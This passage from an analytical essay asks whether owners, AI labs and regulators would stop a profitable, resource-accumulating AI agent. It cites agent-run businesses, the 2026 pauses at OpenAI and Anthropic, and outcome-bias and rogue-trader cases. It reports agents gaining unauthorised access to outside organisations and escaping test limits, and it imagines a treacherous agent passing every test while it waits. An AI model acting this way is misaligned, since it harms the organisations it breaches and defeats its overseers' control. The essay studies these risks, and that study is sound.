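or almost seven years. An owner who lets her agent's account grow on the strength of a few good months may therefore be rewarding luck. The five good years of the imaginary trading firm couldn't show whether its agent was loyal. With returns as variable as these, they might not even show that it was competent.

### Bank accounts, loans and a company to run

Other companies are building services that would let agents handle money with less help. Bottleneck Labs already used bank accounts that software can operate directly. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform meant to let agents run any company, with access to email, telephone and banking. It opened as a research preview with a waiting list.

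An American company called Bank of Bots offers accounts, credit lines and loans to AI agents. The Paypers reports that the company claims to have made the first loan to an agent, which applied for the money, signed the agreement with a digital key and received the funds in a digital wallet. A human operator still had to pass a *know-your-customer check*, in which a financial firm establishes who a customer is, and often who ultimately owns it, before serving it. The agent had not yet repaid the loan when the company announced it.

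The company says it lends because an agent with a prepaid balance stops when the balance runs out, even if it has profitable work waiting. But that stop is also a simple safeguard, because the agent can't continue unless its owner decides to add money. A credit line lets the agent continue unless the lender decides to cut it off, and the lender earns interest as long as it keeps lending.

In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft, said it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI system control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double the business's revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The announcement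 is evidence that investors will fund such a plan, but it doesn't yet show what an agent can do with a company.

### Who pays for the computing

GPT-6 Astra earned many times its computing fees in the vending-machine simulation. Profits like this have been much harder to earn in real businesses, probably because a real shop has to attract the customers that the simulation supplies. Andon Market's sales don't cover the cost of its AI model, the café's often don't either, and Bottleneck Labs' agents had no sales. Project Vend may be an exception, but its reported profits appear to be margins on goods, before subtracting the cost of running Claude. None of these businesses has visibly started the cycle in which profit buys computing power that brings in more profit.

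An agent that can't cover its costs runs only as long as its owner keeps funding it. Once it earns more than it costs, it continues until somebody decides to end it. Step 4 of the chain, in which those who could halt the growth gain from it, applies only to profitable agents, and there is almost no evidence about them.

The largest budget any of these agents received was Luna's $100,000, a hundredth of the imaginary trading firm's yearly profit. No publicly known agent has accumulated resources on a large scale, so nobody has tested whether owners would tolerate it. Public cases may be slightly misleading, because the companies behind them benefit from publicity. Someone whose agent made steady trading profits would have good reason to keep quiet, since rivals could copy it. A few modest successes could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a very large one would be hard to miss.

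The stops so far followed poor results, spam or complaints, and none required an owner to give up a profit. Project Vend is the only one of these businesses that clearly improved, and its owners responded by opening more shops. That is what the claim predicts, but any sensible owner would do the same with a harmless shop. Skyfall's purchase would be a better test, if it goes ahead, because the business would already have customers and revenue. If the AI system then doubled sales by misleading people, the owners would have to choose between keeping the growth and halting the system.

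## Growth and pauses at the AI developers

The businesses that agents have run so far are too small to show what owners do when a great deal of money is at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build many of the models behind those agents, are large enough, but their executives decide what to train, what to sell and how much computing power to buy. Little of the companies' growth therefore counts as accumulation by an AI agent, and their conduct can't show how an owner would treat an agent that had made the money itself.

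They do resemble the trading firm in how they grow. Revenue helps pay for computing power, which is used to build better models, which bring in more revenue. AI also does a growing share of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People also supervised the work, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude controls a quarter of the budget.

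OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's staff gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

### Revenue and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) takes these figures from the document Anthropic filed before its first public sale of shares (its IPO). Auditors check the yearly figures in such filings but usually not the half-yearly ones. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, and many published figures about its finances come from unnamed sources.

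The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives their operating losses for the same quarter. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, report how much each company has promised to spend on computing.

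| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Computing commitments | nearly $900 billion | about $750 billion |

The two companies count revenue differently, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals.

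Reports conflict on OpenAI's *annualised revenue*, which projects recent sales over a whole year. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. The *Wall Street Journal*, also citing unnamed sources, put it at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The lower figure fits much better with a quarter that brought in $10 billion.

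Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor measure of its business. About 90% of it was an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million. Computing was the largest cost, at $8.9 billion, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue.

The computing commitments are far larger than either company's revenue. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal some thirteen years of revenue. OpenAI's equal fifteen years of revenue at $50 billion a year, and it made them for the period to the end of the decade. (In late October Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put Anthropic's total at $441 billion. Either the company signed new contracts within a month or the two totals cover different things.)

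Neither company can meet these commitments unless it keeps growing very fast or investors make up the difference. The commitments make halting more expensive, since a developer that stopped growing might still have to pay for computers it no longer needed. This cost comes from the developers' own contracts, and it arises long before society depends on their systems as it depends on the power grid.

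### Investors who could read about the danger

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest IPO on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filing had listed AI systems acting on their own among the risks to investors, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports. Buyers still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day. They later dipped below $83 but were 45% above that price by early December.

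These buyers could have known about the danger, and they supplied more money. That meets the definition of tolerance given at the start, but it shows little about how they reasoned, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves against lawsuits, and many buyers probably never read them.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, including Nvidia, AMD and TSMC, which design or make AI chips, and Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power. If one of them cut off Anthropic, it would lose a customer and damage its own investment.

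The suppliers have also built their plans around this growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

Investors were less willing to fund OpenAI. It cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking, eventually settling at $1.25 trillion. So financial markets can slow a developer down. But these investors were worried about OpenAI's finances, and an agent that accumulated resources at a steady profit would not raise that concern.

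### The stops of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI immediately suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then resumed it in stages under tighter controls. It also found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a critical level of cyberattack ability.

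OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research but gives no figure for the cost. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

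OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the model as the product of OpenAI's largest training run to date.

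A second pause followed within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. The company did not state the cost of the pause in its announcement.

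Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

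OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI kept releasing other models, including the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 later in the autumn.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is unclear how much the pause cost or when all the work resumed.

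### What stopping cost, and what prompted it

The training pauses did not visibly hurt sales. They fell almost entirely in a quarter when revenue grew by nearly half at both companies. A pause in training delays only later models, while existing products stay on sale.

Even so, a delay has a price. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second quarter and the third. If a two-week pause set all its later growth back by two weeks, and revenue went on rising at that pace, each later quarter would bring in about

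$3.3 billion × 2/13 ≈ $0.5 billion

less than it otherwise would. That is about 5% of the third quarter's revenue, a serious but bearable loss.

Shelving a model that is nearly ready for sale probably costs more. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, a gap of about $12 billion. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources mainly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 Astra might have filled part of the gap, but the outlook may already have allowed for its absence, so the cost of shelving it is unknown.

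OpenAI therefore gave up, or at least risked, some income because of a danger, while it trailed Anthropic in sales. This counts against the blunt claim that companies won't turn off a source of revenue. It also shows that a company can sometimes stop despite competition, at least for a few weeks.

But the developers stopped because of unauthorised access and worrying test results, not because they had become too large or were earning too much. Unauthorised access may also lose a developer customers and lead to lawsuits, so an owner who weighed her profit only against her own expected loss might have made the same decision. An agent waiting for a better moment would cause no breach and might pass every test while its firm grew.

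The evidence about Astra's abilities complicates this reading, because OpenAI acted partly on what the model might be able to do, before anyone had shown that the model itself had done any harm. An owner could set a similar threshold for resources and stop her agent whenever it controlled more than, say, $100 million or 10,000 chips, however well it had behaved. The developers' record suggests that companies will sometimes act on a threshold set in advance, but not that they would choose one that limited profitable growth.

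The pauses were also much narrower than a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of training and testing for days or weeks, but kept their customers and continued to raise money. The trading firm's equivalent would be to suspend work on next year's forecasting model while the current one continued trading.

### Weaker promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

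With this change, Anthropic made the argument from competition part of its own policy. It still paused some of its training six months later, so the change didn't rule out a limited stop. The new condition matters most for a long halt, which could let a rival overtake Anthropic and would be the hardest to justify to shareholders.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the share sale that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. But he didn't say how much confidence would be enough or who would judge. He and his six co-founders own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a pause that cut the share price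 by a tenth would cost them about $15 billion. They may be willing to accept that loss, but they now have much more to lose than before.

The federal government has mostly left the decision to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Its measures concern how companies supervise their systems, not how large they may grow. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

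### Texas stops the growth itself

Texas officials delayed data centre growth for reasons that had little to do with what AI systems might do. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's electricity grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, responded by pausing its first group study of large power users and its approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

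*Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that companies had asked to connect projects to the Texas grid that would use 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, though the state's chief utility regulator expected many of the projects never to materialize. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that residents from both parties feared an unstable grid, pollution from new gas-fired generators and the loss of scarce water.

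The two pauses were incomplete. The environmental regulator approved some construction permits despite the governor's order, then suspended them after campaigners noticed. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that large sites with their own power supply kept growing. One was the Abilene campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

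On 16 November the regulator resumed issuing permits, although ERCOT's audit reports were not due until 10 December. One of the first permits apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. By late November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Abbott had by then lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators passed stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

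Texas is a counterexample to the idea that officials lack grounds to act against growth. Officials there didn't have to show that any data centre had broken the law, because a large site already needed the state's approval to build and to connect. The people who would bear the external costs could also foresee those costs and vote. Jedlička's point that resistance slows technological change fits this case well.

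The same method would be less effective at stopping a firm from accumulating money. A firm that buys shares or signs contracts doesn't need a grid connection for each new deal, and its neighbours may never learn that it has grown. If the trading firm rented its computing power from a supplier in another state, a pause like this would affect it only by raising the rental price, which a very profitable firm could afford more easily than its rivals.

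## How managers and regulators have treated profits they could not explain

Officials in Texas could foresee how new data centres would affect the grid and the water supply, but the owner of a profitable trading agent often knows much less. She may not understand where the profit comes from, and she has to decide whether that is a reason to investigate.

No published experiment seems to have had people supervise an AI agent that makes money in a suspicious way. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments on how people judge results and official inquiries into human traders whose profits were hard to explain.

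### Judging a decision by its result

People show *outcome bias* when they judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for this by pairing the same decision with a good outcome and a bad one. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical cases. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

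The students knew the odds in both versions, so the outcome added no information about the quality of the decision. The experimenters asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. As a group, those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

Twenty students is a tiny sample, but a larger study found the same result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average ratings for the two endings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on who made the decision. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the happy ending would give the decision a higher rating than a random reader of the sad one 71% to 78% of the time. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't matter,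 the difference was still about 0.64 standard deviations.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to trading. Forty people rated choices about money on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On average, they rated taking the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have failed (15.1) than if it would have paid out (9.3).

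An owner who switches off a profitable agent makes this kind of cautious choice. If a rival's similar agent keeps earning money, her investors may conclude that she was wrong to switch hers off, even if she judged the danger correctly.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, the result can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. This evidence is most useful when there is little else to go on, or when decision-makers have reason to lie about their information. The owner of an AI agent may well be in that position, so she can reasonably treat profits as evidence of how well it trades, but not of whether it is loyal.

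### Misconduct with a good result

People may also be more forgiving of misconduct that happens to end well. In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008) reported six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more strongly when it led to harm, even if chance alone decided the outcome. People who had first found the behaviour acceptable changed their minds when they learned it had ended badly. Thinking analytically about the case could override the effect.

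This finding needs some caution. A related paper, *Nameless Harmless = Blameless*, which Gino and Bazerman published with Lisa Shu in 2010, reported a similar pattern from five laboratory studies. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, repeated one of the five, and their main analysis, which they had specified in advance, did not confirm the original result. Bazerman took part in the replication. He has since written, in Many Co-Authors' *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless*, that he no longer stands by the 2010 paper's claims. (Many Co-Authors collects information on who handled the data in papers that Gino co-wrote. Other researchers have accused her of falsifying data in some of her work, which she denies.)

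The failed replication concerns the 2010 paper, not *No harm, no foul*, and the general idea that outcomes affect moral judgements doesn't depend on either paper. Nobes (2023) lists ten studies by other researchers, going back to 1966, that found a strong effect. We can therefore be fairly confident that the effect exists, but not about how large it is in any particular setting.

*Assessing ethical behavior* is the closest research to the case of a manager with an unethical star employee, and it borrowed its method from staff appraisals. Business students, and then MBA students with full-time jobs, read descriptions of an employee and rated how ethically the employee had behaved. In both groups, the employee's results influenced the ratings.

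None of these raters had money at stake. A real manager's bonus may depend on the star's results, which would give her another reason to be lenient. She may also be held responsible for the misconduct if it comes out, which would make her stricter. The experiments can't show which pressure is stronger.

### Asking a machine to cheat

An owner affects her agent's conduct through her instructions, before there are any results to judge. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest player could expect 35 cents and a player who always reported a six earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in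 one of three ways.

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for the half who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it, which makes it easier for them to still think of themselves as honest.

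The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues used the reported rolls as their measure, so the way they classified the dial settings can't explain all of the difference.

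In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than humans. About half of the human agents asked to cheat fully refused, although they were paid to comply, while GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it.

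These models are now old, and some newer ones refuse more often, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with collusion in the vending-machine simulations. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date. An owner who tells her agent to make as much money as possible has in effect set the dial to profit, and she may benefit from misconduct that she would never have explicitly ordered.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people became more cooperative when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. The effect of delegation therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task.

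The owner's responsibility for what her agent does is also unsettled. The researcher Eugene Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the simplest answer may be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible, assuming they will monitor it. He also noted that an agent's written reasoning can resemble the "guilty mind" that criminal courts look for in a person. An owner who reads those records may learn about misconduct early, but she can then no longer claim she didn't know, which gives her some reason not to read them if the agent is profitable.

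### Profits too large for a safe business

The supervisors of human traders had no such records of the traders' thinking. Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a British bank. He was supposed to exploit small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Japan, which carries little risk and should normally earn little. According to the *Report of the Board of Banking Supervision Inquiry into the Circumstances of the Collapse of Barings* (1995), he reported revenue of £28.5 million from this trading in 1994. By year's end he had hidden losses of about £208 million in an account numbered 88888.

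The bank's internal auditors nearly discovered this. They visited Singapore in the summer of 1994, partly to check whether Leeson had broken any rules to earn such exceptional profits. They noticed that he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, and warned that he could override the controls. But they accepted the profits as genuine, and managers still hadn't properly separated the two jobs when the bank failed.

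In January 1995 the Singapore exchange also raised questions about Leeson's trading. Barings' London office kept sending money to support his positions, about £742 million by late February. His managers believed that he ran a safe and very profitable business, which seemed to them to explain his requests.

Nobody at Barings decided to stop Leeson. Japanese share prices fell after the Kobe earthquake in January, his losses multiplied, and he fled on 23 February. Staff discovered the full losses only after he had gone. They came to £827 million and ruined the bank. The inquiry criticised Barings' managers for not asking how a business with so little risk could make so much money.

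### Real gains that nobody had authorised

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, is a closer parallel to an AI agent that makes real profits. He made enormous unauthorised bets on share indices and entered fictitious trades to make them appear balanced. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's inspectors, he had made about €1.4 billion by the end of 2007. He reported only about €43 million of it, because a larger figure would have exposed the size of his positions.

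The inspectors counted more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading between 2006 and early 2008. Most went to staff who checked and recorded trades. They usually asked him for an explanation and corrected the entry without checking whether his story made sense. In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where he did much of his trading, asked the bank about his strategy, and the bank passed on his explanation. Even the profit he admitted to was remarkably high for his job, but his managers didn't look closely at how he had earned it.

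The bank finally caught Kerviel in January 2008, when staff doing a routine calculation of how much capital it needed noticed an unusually large exposure to a small broker. Kerviel then named a different trading partner, but that firm didn't recognise the trades. The bank closed positions worth about €50 billion in falling markets and lost €4.9 billion.

Kerviel maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and left him alone as long as he made money, which the bank denied. The courts convicted him, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

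If the bank had discovered everything in December 2007, it would have found a trader who had broken its rules and earned it €1.4 billion. It would have had strong reasons to stop him, since he could have lost several times that amount in one bad month. It might also have been tempted to keep the money and handle the matter quietly. The collapse came before the bank had to choose, so the case can't show what it would have done with a trader it knew was breaking the rules profitably.

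### A record too steady to be true

Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, deceived regulators as well as clients. He reported steady gains for decades but used new clients' money to pay the old ones. The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined how the agency missed this in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). The SEC received six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008 and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never properly checked whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

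Some of the complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who argued that no honest strategy could produce such regular returns. The apparent profit was the main evidence against Madoff, but it still misled investigators. One team of examiners focused on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, which would have been illegal but would have meant that the profits were real. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house, which keeps independent records of who owns which shares. He expected them to discover the fraud within days, but they never used the number to check his trades.

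The inquiries may have made matters worse, because Madoff could tell hesitant clients that the SEC had examined his firm and found no fraud. His scheme ended in December 2008, during the financial crisis, when clients asked for about $7 billion that he didn't have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him.

Suppose that one fund manager in a hundred is a fraud. A fraud has a 50% chance of reporting a record as steady as Madoff's, while an honest manager has a chance of only 1 in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that a manager with such a record is a fraud is

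(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

An investigator who reasoned this way would have treated the record as a serious warning. But an AI agent with an extraordinary record may simply trade better than people do, an innocent explanation that Madoff lacked. If an honest agent had a 20% chance of achieving the same record, the probability of misconduct would be only about 2.5%. People will therefore find unexplained profits less suspicious the more capable they believe AI agents to be.

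Leeson and Madoff invented their profits, and Kerviel relied on fictitious trades, so a telephone call to the right institution could have exposed each of them. Such a check would not catch a treacherous AI agent that makes real trades and keeps accurate accounts.

### The cases that never became famous

These three cases are well known because they ended in disaster. Baron and Hershey observe that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. If managers had investigated 95 out of 100 suspicious profits and ignored five, those five would still supply nearly all the famous examples. Nobody knows what proportion managers have actually ignored. Authorities have sometimes stepped in while a business was still making money.

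The inquiries may themselves be affected by outcome bias, because investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the alerts that mattered. A large bank produces a great many alerts, most of them with harmless causes, and the staff who accepted Kerviel's explanations had probably heard similar ones that were true. The simple checks that nobody made are therefore better evidence of poor supervision than the more than 70 alerts about him.

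The managers at Barings believed their trader was profitable, and they would have stopped him at once if they had known he was losing money. Their mistake shows that apparent profit can discourage inquiry, but not that people will knowingly accept harm for the sake of real profits.

### Weighing known harm against income

Reuters described such a choice in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025). According to internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud.

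Meta's systems banned an advertiser only if they rated the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Suspicious advertisers below that level could stay, though Meta charged them more to discourage them. If the ratings were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% would have been frauds, and all 100 could have kept advertising.

The documents also compared the income with the likely penalties. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements that carried the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Under the simple rule, an owner who cares only about money would continue even if she were certain to pay the full fine every year. The comparison is rough, because revenue isn't profit and scams may also drive away users and honest advertisers. Still, Meta's situation closely resembles the case in which most of the harm is an external cost.

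Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements. He also said that Meta had reduced users' reports of scam advertisements by 58% over 18 months and had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

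The documents support part of that reply, since they include plans to reduce the share of revenue from such advertisements to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Meta's managers seem to have chosen a pace of reduction that the company could afford. According to Reuters, the team responsible for questionable advertisers could not take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of 2025. Stone said this figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit.

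The case concerns people who ran an advertising system, not an AI agent that accumulated resources, and the evidence comes from one news organisation's selection of leaked documents. But the profits were real, and the managers knew about the harm. The owner of the trading firm could easily make a similar arrangement by hiring staff to investigate her agent's suspicious trades, capping the profit they may give up each year, and leaving the agent running once they reach the cap.

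## Whether competition law can stop a firm for growing

If an owner leaves her profitable agent running, a public authority may still step in. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil, the dominant American oil company, into 34 companies. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. Both were broken up even though they were profitable and among the most successful businesses in the country.

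These break-ups show that a state can dismantle a very large firm against its owners' wishes. They are weaker evidence that a state would do so merely because the firm had grown. Competition law is mostly about *market power*, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level in a defined market, and about how firms get and keep it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report, counts both cases among the law's successes. But it also recounts how the judges in the Standard Oil case rejected the government's view that a monopoly is illegal however a firm came by it. (The department withdrew the report in 2009 because it thought the approach too lenient, but the rulings it describes still stand.)

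### How American law treats growth

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of American trade. Congress didn't define the word, so judges have had to decide when growth becomes an offence. They came closest to condemning growth itself in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the Second Circuit federal appeal court's ruling on Alcoa, then the only American producer of new aluminium.

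Alcoa's market share depended on what the court counted. It was about 33% counting recycled metal but not the aluminium Alcoa used in its own products, about 64% counting both, and over 90% counting only new metal. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough. He used the highest figure because Alcoa had made the metal that others later recycled, and so had controlled that supply too.

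Alcoa had earned only about 10% a year on its capital. The government objected that this calculation counted past profits as capital, but Hand rejected this because shareholders who leave profits in a business are in effect investing new money. By that reasoning, the trading firm's reinvestment of $6 million a year raises no legal question on its own.

Modest profits were no defence either, because Congress had forbidden monopolies whether or not they charged fair prices. Hand made an exception for a competitor who outlasts his rivals through skill, saying he "must not be turned upon when he wins". Alcoa didn't qualify, because it had kept "doubling and redoubling its capacity" before anyone else could enter the market. Its output grew roughly 10% a year, from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934. Hand was willing to assume that Alcoa had done nothing dishonest in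 those years.

Read literally, the ruling would give officials a ground for acting against an AI-run firm that met every new demand before a rival could. Later decisions have largely abandoned that reading. Under the two-part test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Grinnell Corporation* (1966), a firm breaks the law only if it has monopoly power and has deliberately acquired or maintained it by something other than a better product, business acumen or historical accident. Grinnell controlled three alarm companies with over 87% of their market. Those companies had bought 30 other businesses, divided up territories and threatened firms that considered competing, so the judges had little difficulty finding that the second part of the test was met.

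The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004) went further in protecting successful firms. A customer complained that Verizon, a telephone company, had given rivals poor access to its network. The judges held that competition law imposes no general duty to help rivals, and worried that mistaken rulings would discourage the competition the law is meant to protect. In a passage that WilmerHale's *Antitrust Update* (2004) reprints, they also called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", because the hope of such profits attracts talented people and encourages them to take risks.

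*Exclusionary conduct*, which means keeping rivals out by some method other than serving customers better, remains illegal. Building capacity seldom qualifies. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, dismissed a complaint against the chemical company DuPont, which had expanded ahead of demand to capture most of the growth in the market for a white pigment.

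Successful cases also involve very high market shares. *Single-Firm Conduct*, a chapter in a 2017 American Bar Association handbook, lists shares of 80% to 95% in recent government cases against Intel, Rambus, Qualcomm and Microsoft. The trading firm would have to dominate some market before anyone could use this law against it. Even then, winning its share through better forecasts would probably count as business acumen, whether a person or an AI agent made the forecasts.

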